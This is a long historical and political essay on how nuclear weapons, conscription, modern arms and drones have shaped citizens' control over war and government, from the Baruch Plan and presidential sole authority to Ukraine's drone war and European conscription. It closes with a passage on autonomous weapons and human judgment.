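### The Baruch Plan

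For a few months after the war, the American government seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. Early in 1946, consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They doubted that inspectors could catch a government cheating if it ran its own uranium plants. They proposed instead a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that, if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would have a long lead in building bombs.

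Bernard Baruch, a financier President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every state destroy its bombs within three months. Compliance checks would come afterwards, and the veto would remain.

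The two plans differed most in who had to take a risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets while the United States still had bombs, whereas under Gromyko's the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building some. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

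Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", because several causes would each have been enough. By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later belief that Stalin would never have given it up. The United States was sending its soldiers home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe, and the bomb was already making up for the missing troops. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

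### How the decision came to rest with one person

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses army cables to show that generals drafted the order and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it. Truman took control on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. The army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people.

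The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bombs from the army to a civilian commission appointed by the president. It let the president hand weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that this wording is still in federal law. The act also made information about designing and producing atomic weapons secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the commission released it.

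Secrecy had weakened Congress even before the act. Congress had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about one of the project's plants, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter.

In 1948 some officials wanted to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which then had no locks. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He wanted the president alone to decide, in order to prevent the bombs' use, and his National Security Council adopted that rule in September. The power of one office-holder to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent is called sole authority.

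Missiles changed the reason for giving the president sole authority over nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s American bomber crews expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 they planned for two hours. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, officials defended sole authority as the quickest way to respond. For a time, presidents also gave some commanders advance permission to fire nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. The permission for air defence weapons lasted until 1992.

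### Ten minutes

If satellites detect a missile launch, officers at several command centres assess the warning and then bring the president into an emergency conference. A military aide who follows him everywhere carries a briefcase with a list of prepared strikes. The president picks one and proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, and the Pentagon sends crews a coded order about 150 characters long. Crews can launch land-based missiles within two minutes of receiving the order and submarine missiles in about fifteen, and nobody can recall the missiles once launched. Knight-Boyle cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote that he had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could reason at such a time.

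The procedure also makes refusal by the crews less effective than it was at Kiel in 1918, when a few hundred stokers stopped a fleet. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, but two crews are enough to launch them all, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews, six of the ten officers, refused.

More people could resist a president who ordered a first strike with no warning of an attack. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse an illegal order. But no court would rule on the order beforehand, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command states that advisers must carry out the president's decision. The main safeguard is therefore a few officers' judgement of whether the order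 is legal.

In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. A bill of January 2025 would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike, and another from that May would require the defence secretary to certify that the order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle doubts that either would work well, partly because officials might disagree about whether an attack had already begun. Requiring a second person's consent could also make retaliation less reliable. If each of two people has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dead or out of reach, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 19 per cent.

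The rule has survived the arguments of 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications still described a network of perhaps 250 systems that serves the president's authority. During that year's war with Iran, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned that the president might turn to nuclear weapons. In September the newsletter article *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) published testimony in which a senior Pentagon official said the department was giving the president more nuclear options. According to *Nuclear command and control*, American diplomats have promised to keep a "human in the loop", but that promise does not require a second person to be involved.

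Pakistan's rules look more collective, but a committee can spread the decision among more people without making any of them answer to voters. Since 2000 a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, now chaired by the prime minister, has been in charge of the country's weapons. In practice the army, which has ruled Pakistan for about three decades in all, dominates nuclear planning. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the advice of its chief. Britain, by contrast, leaves the decision to its prime minister, whom the House of Commons can remove by a simple majority.

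### Can a people govern itself and keep the bomb?

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Robert Dahl argued that Americans had stopped governing themselves on nuclear strategy and had left it to guardians, Plato's term for rulers who supposedly know better than the people. He thought experts might know what a warhead does, but had no special competence on the moral question of how much risk of catastrophe to accept for how much safety. He believed ordinary citizens could learn enough to judge that question. In a later book, he proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen people spend a year studying a single issue.

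In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills focuses more on how the bomb changed the rest of government. He presents the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budget and obedience to the president, as the model for the secret agencies and undeclared wars that followed. He argues that Americans came to accept permanent emergency powers because the president might have to start a nuclear war at any moment.

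Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons take away soldiers' power to refuse a war. A conventional war needs consent from the legislature that declares it and from the many people who agree to fight, and either can stop it by refusing. A nuclear strike needs neither's consent, so Scarry concludes that the weapons violate the American constitution and that the country must give them up. She probably overstates how freely conscripts consented in the past, but mass refusals did sometimes help to end wars, and a nuclear force rules them out.

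The political scientist Daniel Deudney traces the problem to the lack of restraint between states. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that fast weapons held by rival states push each country towards letting one person decide whether to use them, which he regards as a form of despotism. No country can safely solve this alone, so arms control that slows the weapons down protects free government at home as well as peace abroad.

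These writers would want different reforms. The citizens in Dahl's proposal could decide whether to keep land-based missiles on alert, but they could not meet in the ten minutes available for a launch decision. More openness would address much of Wills's complaint but little of Scarry's. Deudney's solution depends on cooperation between rival governments, which in 1946 could not agree on who should act first.

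### Budgets, protests and elections

Elected legislatures still pay for the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces cites an estimate of $946 billion for American nuclear forces over ten years, all of which Congress must approve. Congress used this power in 1985 to limit the new MX missile to 50 launchers when Reagan wanted 100, and again twenty years later to refuse money for a bomb designed to destroy bunkers.

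Protest had some influence too. Fear of radioactive fallout in milk helped build support for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. In June 1982 about a million people in New York demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons, and five years later Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. The protesters' influence is hard to separate from what the two leaders already wanted. The gains can also expire, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces did in February 2026. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but they agreed no limits.

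Nuclear democracies have also remained democracies. Voters in the United States, Britain, France and India have removed governments many times since those countries acquired the bomb. India's prime minister suspended civil liberties and postponed elections in 1975, a year after the country's first test, but she lost the election she called in 1977. This record is strong evidence against any claim that the bomb brings general despotism, but it does not refute the arguments of Dahl or Scarry, who were writing about a single decision that voters could never reverse.

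Congress's loss of control over war is harder to attribute to the bomb. Presidents sent forces abroad without a declaration of war long before 1945, and Congress has not declared one since 1942. Mascaro (2026), in *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*, reported that the president had ordered the attack on Iran without Congress's approval. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, accuse him of later defying Congress over the war. In October Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, urged lawmakers to supervise the Pentagon more closely. But the attack used conventional weapons. Sole authority may have accustomed Americans to presidents who start wars alone, as Wills argues, but a professional army and a weak legislature could have had the same effect.

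### What the bomb is worth against your own people

A government can hardly use a nuclear weapon on its own capital. In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device in the Sahara at the time and set it off during the revolt, perhaps to keep it from the rebels, but this did nothing to defeat them. Conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them to disobey the generals, and so many did that the revolt collapsed within days.

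The largest test began in the Soviet Union on 18 August 1991, when senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They disconnected the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The defence minister had a second briefcase, and the chief of the general staff, who cooperated with the plotters, had the third. The plotters probably controlled some 30,000 warheads for about three days.

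They also sent several thousand troops and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, was resisting the coup. To win, the plotters needed men who would storm the building and shoot civilians. Officers of the KGB's own assault unit refused, and some tank crews changed sides. Three protesters died before the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city. In December more than 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine chose independence, although Moscow controlled the missiles on Ukrainian soil. The Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year.

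Economic decline, nationalism and Gorbachev's own reforms explain most of the Soviet collapse. Nuclear warheads could not hold the republics together or make soldiers obey. They may still have helped deter foreign attack, since no foreign army tried to take advantage of the collapse.

A bomb might also raise a government's prestige, but the effect can be brief. Crowds celebrated when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered Pakistan's first tests in May 1998, but the army overthrew him seventeen months later. South Africa's white minority government built six bombs, then dismantled them while it was preparing to negotiate with the Black majority.

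### North Korea

The Kim family's methods of ruling North Korea do not require nuclear weapons, though the government looks at first like the stable nuclear tyranny that Orwell feared. The family had ruled for almost sixty years before the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and had survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. It rules through informers, neighbourhood groups that watch every household, and a system that ranks families by their supposed loyalty. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that 80,000 to 120,000 people were in political prison camps.

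North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its regime from foreign attack. Its officials often mention Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. The American attack on Iran, which had no bomb, can only have strengthened their belief that they need one. North Korea has refused to negotiate over its weapons since talks broke down in 2019. However, the regime had some protection even before it had the bomb, because its artillery had threatened the South Korean capital for decades.

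Protection from invasion may help a dictator at home indirectly, because rebels can no longer hope for a foreign army like those that helped Athenian oligarchs in 404 and 322 BC. But Kim Jong Un still needs his own soldiers. North Korea's armed forces number about 1.2 million, nearly 5 per cent of the population, and men serve for up to ten years. This is another large army under strict control whose members have little leverage.

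### Why conscription outlasted Hiroshima

Other nuclear states also went on drafting soldiers. The table gives approximate sizes for all the armed forces.

| Country | First nuclear test | Conscription afterwards | Size of armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Lapsed in 1947, returned in 1948, ended in 1973 | 1.4 million in 1948, 3.6 million in 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Continued, and Russia still has it | 5.8 million in 1955, 3.6 million in 1960 |
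| Britain | 1952 | Last call-up in 1960 | 690,000 in 1957, 420,000 in 1963 |
| France | 1960 | Last conscripts left in 2001 | 1 million in 1960, 500,000 in 1970 |

Brodie had expected part of this. He wanted a small professional force to invade the enemy, but also a large army of trained citizens to resist invasion, because there would be no time to train anyone once the bombs fell. Governments kept conscripts mostly for wars fought without the bomb. The United States drafted about 1.5 million men during the Korean War and nearly 1.9 million during the Vietnam War. France sent hundreds of thousands of conscripts to Algeria.

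Once both superpowers could destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons, neither could credibly threaten to do so over a border incident or a blocked road to Berlin, so they needed soldiers to respond to such disputes. West Germany, which had no bomb of its own, brought back conscription in 1956 to help defend the front line in Europe.

Britain and the Soviet Union both tried to replace soldiers with nuclear weapons. In 1957 Britain announced that it would end conscription and rely more on nuclear deterrence, though it also wanted to save money and had little tradition of peacetime conscription. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that rockets would let him cut another 1.2 million men from the armed forces, but he suspended the cuts the next year during a crisis over Berlin. Great powers' wartime armies generally began to shrink only around 1970, a quarter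 of a century after Hiroshima, so the bomb alone is unlikely to have caused the decline.

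## Smaller armies, costlier weapons and drones since 1970

The United States had about 3.5 million people in its armed forces in 1968 and has about 1.3 million now, although its population has grown by roughly 70 per cent. Its weapons have become far more expensive: the P-51, one of the best fighters of the Second World War, cost about $51,000 in 1945, or less than $1 million in today's money, while an F-35 costs more than $80 million. Yet democracy spread faster in the three decades after 1970 than it ever had before, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people won the vote partly because states needed them as soldiers.

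### Scoring states by their weapons

The fullest evidence on whether modern arms help rulers against their own people comes from Hariri and Wingender. They used about 500 sources, including arms makers' trade registers and declassified government reports, to work out when each state adopted each of 29 military technologies. These were seven types of small arms, two of machine guns, five of artillery, five of tanks, seven of fighter aircraft, two of combat helicopters and one of armed drones.

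A state scores one point for every technology it uses or has replaced with a better one of the same kind. An army with box-magazine rifles, automatic machine guns and artillery with recoil mechanisms, but no tanks or aircraft, gets 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 points. The score does not depend on quantity, so one armed drone adds as much as a thousand. It also gives every technology equal weight, although a new tank may matter less than a new rifle to a government facing a crowd. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes an updated version of the data, which covers 31 technologies and includes ballistic missiles.

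By this measure, poor countries have armed themselves much faster than they have grown rich. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per head than the richest had in 1820, but they had adopted as many of the weapons as the richest had in the 1960s, according to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*. Small arms have stayed cheap. An assault rifle costs the American government about 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century.

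Hariri and Wingender's 2024 paper links this coercive imbalance to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials between 1850 and 2010, as The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* explains. The paper also finds that, among states with the same military budget, those with better arms have fewer soldiers, which is direct evidence that these weapons save labour.

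### Uprisings against well-armed rulers

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) studied all independent states between 1820 and 2010. They estimate that an autocracy with the most advanced weapons is now about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in any given year than one with the least advanced. Scientia converts this to 14 points over ten years. That is too high, because a steady annual gap of 1.3 points cannot produce more than about 12. If 2.6 per cent of poorly armed autocracies and 1.3 per cent of well-armed ones became democracies each year, about 23 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second would have done so after ten years, a gap of 11 points.

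Repression is the obvious explanation, because uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of transitions to democracy in this period, according to *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, a 2025 University of Copenhagen paper by Hariri and Wingender. They divided autocracies into those with more and less advanced arms than the median, after allowing for income and lasting differences between regimes, and compared what happened after people began to resist. Where arms were less advanced, resistance raised the likelihood of democratisation by about 15 percentage points after one year, and it stayed higher for several years. Where arms were more advanced, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

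Since 1816, less well-armed autocracies have become democracies about twice as often as better-armed ones. Most of that difference arose before the Second World War or after 1989. The Cold War may have been an exception because the superpowers kept some weak governments in power and undermined others, regardless of how well armed those governments were.

Advanced arms did not protect rulers against military coups. The officers who control the weapons can turn them on the ruler, though new equipment may also make them less inclined to do so. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised governments that feared their armies to buy them tanks and aircraft, writing, "Give them toys." The two effects may cancel out. In the earlier model of concession and repression, better weapons make a crowd easier to control but do not guarantee the loyalty of the people who hold them.

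The same weapons also help in wars between states. In 103 wars between 1816 and 2007, attackers with more advanced arms than their opponents won 89 per cent of the time, while attackers with less advanced arms won 50 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the better-armed attackers also had more wealth and industry. A government that buys modern arms because it fears its neighbours can therefore also become harder for its own people to remove.

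### Did the weapons cause the difference?

Rulers choose when to buy weapons, so simply comparing well-armed and poorly armed autocracies could mislead. Hariri and Wingender instead predict each state's level of arms by adding up the weapons that other states have adopted, giving nearer states more weight. An adopter 500 kilometres away counts four times as much as one 2,000 kilometres away. They find that states with a higher predicted level of arms are less likely to become democracies.

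This method works only if weapons in nearby countries affect a state's chance of democracy solely through that state's own weapons. A well-armed region might also be richer, trade more or fight more wars, and any of these could affect democracy. Hariri and Wingender reported that their geographical measure had no clear link with incomes, trade, wars or smaller military disputes.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, re-ran the analysis with more weight on newer weapons, and with one country, decade or region left out at a time. The main results hardly changed. Their check on the geographical measure was less reassuring. They shuffled its values at random 1,000 times and counted how often chance produced a link as strong as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars between states, and never for trade or military disputes. The measure therefore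 seems to be related to all four, which leaves room for other explanations.

The shuffling may exaggerate the problem. Real arsenals change slowly from year to year, and shuffling destroys that continuity, which makes chance links look rarer than they are. Sen and colleagues also lacked the computing time to rebuild the measure for each test. Hariri and Wingender have a good case that modern arms help autocrats survive, but the size of the effect, 1.3 points, is much less certain than its direction.

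### Why democracy spread as armies shrank

In April 1974 Portuguese officers, tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years. Free elections followed within a year. Greece and Spain soon became democracies too, then much of Latin America, parts of Asia, and after 1989 most of eastern Europe. In *Is the Third Wave Over?* (1996), Larry Diamond counted 39 democracies in 1974 and 117 in 1995.

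This does not contradict Hariri and Wingender's results, because their method compares autocracies with one another in the same year, which removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once. If the collapse of Soviet power made every dictatorship more fragile, the well-armed ones could still have been less likely to fall than the rest. Their data can therefore help explain which autocracies fell, but not why so many fell between 1974 and 1995.

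Weapons did little to protect a government without men willing to use them. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen, and its army had modern Soviet tanks. But the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save its allies, local party leaders called for restraint, and the commanders let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

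The spread of democracy is stronger evidence against the idea that people's political power depends on military service. Mass armies may have helped people win the vote in 1918, but they do not seem to have been necessary by 1989. Spain, Chile, South Korea and Poland all still had conscription when they became democracies, but none was fighting a mass war, and their governments did not extend the vote in exchange for service. People there instead used strikes, elections, churches, unions and foreign pressure.

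The trend has since reversed. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), by staff of the American organisation Freedom House, reports that freedom declined worldwide in 2025 for the twentieth year running. The share of people living in countries that Freedom House rates as free fell from 46 per cent in 2005 to 21 per cent. India accounts for well over half of this fall, because it has more than a sixth of the world's people and Freedom House moved it to "partly free" in 2021. Much of the decline in freedom came from elected leaders who weakened courts and the press without needing military force, as in Turkey.

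### Unarmed campaigns and their recent failures

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government or win independence. Of these, 325 relied mainly on nonviolent methods such as strikes and demonstrations. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign counts as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak.

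Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society. They are therefore more likely to include relatives of police officers and ministers, and more likely to persuade soldiers, officials and business owners to stop cooperating with the government. Governments also seem more reluctant to massacre unarmed opponents. A Peace Science Digest summary of an earlier article of Chenoweth's reports mass killings in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones since 1955.

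Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, dispute the comparison. They re-analysed the data behind Chenoweth's 2011 book with Maria Stephan, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, and found that some results were misreported and that estimates changed with small, reasonable adjustments to the method. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones, though they find no evidence that nonviolence backfires. People may choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, which would make those methods look more effective than they are.

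The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s and fell below 34 per cent in the 2010s, when 8 per cent of violent campaigns succeeded. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, but this figure covers a narrower group of campaigns.

Better weapons are unlikely to explain the drop, because most autocracies already had tanks, helicopters and assault rifles in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributes it more to changes in the campaigns. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.35 million people compared with 650,000. Campaigns also came to rely on street protests that they could organise quickly online, and made less use of strikes, which do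 more damage to a government.

Governments have also learned to use spyware, censorship and laws against foreign funding to find and weaken opponents before a crowd can form (Cebul 2025, *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*). Soldiers who change sides usually do so when they face a crowd and have to decide whether to shoot. If the police arrest the organisers at home, most soldiers never have to make that decision.

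Crowds can still bring down governments that are willing to kill. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters in July 2024, which only brought more people onto the streets. In August the army's commander told the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, that his troops would not enforce her curfew by shooting civilians, and she fled to India. In February 2026 Bangladesh held what CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, calls the country's first credible election in almost two decades. But in Tanzania, security forces killed more than a thousand people after an election in late 2025, and the government stayed in power.

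### Does conscription restrain leaders?

Labour-saving weapons may also weaken people's control over wars abroad. When a government needs conscripts, a voter who supports a war may have to send a son to fight it. In survey experiments for *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) described a possible war to Americans and varied whether the country would use a draft or volunteers. Support was lower with a draft, which they attribute mainly to self-interest rather than a general belief that conscription is wrong. People may respond differently to a real war.

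The Vietnam draft lottery provides real-world evidence. In December 1969 officials drew birthdays from a glass jar to decide the order in which they would call up young men. In 1970 the army called only men whose birthdays were among the first 195 of the 366 drawn. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used a survey that interviewed the same people as school leavers in 1965 and again in 1973. They focused on men who had been heading for college, because student deferments had kept many of them out of the army until the lottery.

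Men with low draft numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high ones. Many abandoned the party they had supported as teenagers, and some of the difference remained in the 1990s. The risk of being sent to war was enough to produce the difference, and having served in the army did not explain it. Officials had mixed the birthdays badly, so men born late in the year tended to get low numbers, but this should have little effect on the comparison, since people born in December are much like people born in May.

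Neither study shows that conscription prevents wars. The United States drafted men for Korea and Vietnam, and fought on in Vietnam for more than three years after the draft lottery. *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?* (Choi and James, 2003) found that countries with conscript armies got into more military disputes than those with volunteer armies, though countries with dangerous neighbours also have more reason to conscript. Conscription probably makes a long war harder to sustain once voters see the casualties, but it does less to stop a leader from starting one.

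### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

In 2011 the American government argued that a war without ground troops might not need Congress's consent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed in response to Vietnam, requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Withdrawal can take another 30 days. On 19 March 2011 the United States began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians, and then handed command to NATO. The 60 days ran out on 20 May, and Congress had not authorised the operation.

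President Barack Obama's administration replied in June that the law did not apply. American forces were mostly refuelling other countries' aircraft and gathering intelligence, but they also carried out some strikes with aircraft and drones. The administration said these operations did not amount to hostilities because they involved no "sustained fighting or active exchanges of fire with hostile forces", no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading before the Senate. According to *The New York Times*, senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed, and Obama overruled them.

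Congress could have ended the operation but did not. On 24 June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising it, then rejected a bill to cut off most of its funding by 238 to 180. The operation lasted until October, cost the United States about $1.1 billion and killed no Americans in combat. Low casualties gave lawyers an argument for leaving Congress out and gave its members little reason to insist on a say. Donald Trump's administration followed this precedent in November 2025, when it told Congress that its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs were not hostilities either, largely because drones carried them out at a safe distance from American personnel.

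### Drones and infantry in Ukraine

Libya's forces could do little harm to the aircraft that bombed them. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on a far larger scale since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Ukrainian officials say the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Most are small quadcopters that a pilot flies into a target using video from an onboard camera. They cost about $500 each, less than many artillery shells.

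In a February 2025 report for the British research institute RUSI, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that such drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of the drones failed to reach their target because of jamming, weather, faults or mistakes. If 70 per cent fail, an army needs on average more than three drones to get one through. Destroying a tank may take several hits.

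Drones and ground robots can reduce the number of soldiers an army needs and keep more of them out of danger. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone force, said in 2025 that his force made up about 2 per cent of the military but accounted for about a third of the targets destroyed. Ground robots carry ammunition forward and bring back the wounded along roads where drones would kill a driver. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade said it had used them to take Russian soldiers prisoner.

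But in January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's armed forces numbered 880,000, more than three times their size before the invasion. That was roughly 3 per cent of the population under the government's control, close to the great powers' average in twentieth-century wars. A year later the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and some 2 million men were wanted for avoiding the draft. Some infantry units had only a fraction of the soldiers they were meant to have.

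Part of the shortage arises because drones cannot hold ground. A drone can hit a man crossing a field, but soldiers still have to occupy the ruined house on the other side, in all weather. Because drones may kill replacements on their way to the front, two or three men can end up holding a position for months. Drones also need crews, and a typical one has a pilot, a navigator and someone to prepare the explosives. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator, a much larger drone, in the air around the clock took 168 people, more than an F-16 fighter needed for a mission.

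Ukrainians have kept some leverage over their government because it needs them. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum age for the draft from 27 to 25, but Zelensky did not sign the law until April 2024, and the government then refused American suggestions to lower it to 18. In 2025 it offered men aged 18 to 24 about $24,000 to sign up for a year. In July 2025 thousands protested when parliament weakened two anti-corruption agencies. Parliament restored the agencies' powers within ten days, though the European Union had also objected. Soldiers already at the front have had less success, and in 2024 parliament dropped a plan to let them go home after three years.

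Russia has relied more on money. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of men left the country. The government has since avoided another large call-up, and some regions have paid recruits signing bonuses worth more than a year's average wages. It also brought in more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers. This fits Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which a ruler can pay soldiers instead of offering them political rights. But Russia would hardly have paid so much if drones had made infantry unnecessary.

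### Cheap drones in civil wars

A $500 drone is the kind of weapon Orwell thought would help common people. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, its opponents bought commercial drones and fitted them with homemade bombs. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used such drones to help overrun more than a hundred military posts. The army had jets, helicopters and artillery, but too few men willing to hold remote bases. In February 2024 it began enforcing a conscription law that earlier governments had not used.

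The army also bought drones and jammers, many of them from China, and recovered some of the lost ground. Cheap drones gave the rebels an advantage only until the army could counter them, which is the condition Orwell attached to his rule. A village that could make its own muskets cannot make the motors, batteries and radio chips that drones need. Most of these parts come from Chinese factories, so Beijing's export decisions can also affect which side gets them.

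Drones have so far helped armed rebels more than unarmed crowds. A few dozen people with workshops and money can harass an army with drones, without needing the hundreds of thousands of supporters that make soldiers change sides. If small armed groups replace mass campaigns, resistance may therefore do less to give ordinary people a say in what follows.

### Conscription returns to Europe

Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 led several European countries to bring back the conscription they had given up after the Cold War.

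| Country | Stopped | Decided to restore | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2008 | 2015 | Up to nine months for selected men |
| Sweden | 2010 | 2017 | Up to 15 months for selected men and women |
| Latvia | 2006 | 2023 | 11 months for men, with a lottery if too few volunteer |
| Croatia | 2008 | 2025 | Two months of basic training for men |

Denmark, which never abolished conscription, extended its draft lottery to women in July 2025. Germany kept military service voluntary. In December 2025 its parliament voted to require men turning 18 to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and to offer volunteers about €2,600 a month. Parliament could introduce a draft through a separate vote if too few people volunteered. Germany had about 184,000 soldiers and wanted 260,000 by 2035. Thousands of school pupils went on strike on the day of the December vote.

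These governments concluded that they could not defend a long land border with professionals and machines alone, but they are not rebuilding mass armies. Sweden has been training about 7,000 conscripts a year, roughly 6 per cent of an age group, whereas in the 1960s it trained most young men. Croatia planned for about 4,000 a year. A government that needs so few conscripts can choose people who do not mind serving, and loses little if a few refuse.

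Conscripts in these countries also have the vote already, so any bargain over service has to involve something else, so far mostly pay, housing and help with studies. Conscription may have a larger effect on decisions about war, if Horowitz and Levendusky are right that people who might have to fight are harder to persuade to support one.

### A robot command and rules for its weapons

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones without bringing back the draft. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (DefenseScoop, December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's name covers more than strictly autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person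 choosing each one. Many drones in Ukraine steer themselves only over the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has picked the target, so that jamming cannot stop the attack.

That difference affects how many people can refuse to carry out an attack. An army that needs a pilot for every attack needs thousands of people who are willing to kill, and any of them can object to a particular target. If the weapon selects its own targets, the decision moves to the few people who write its instructions and order its release. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

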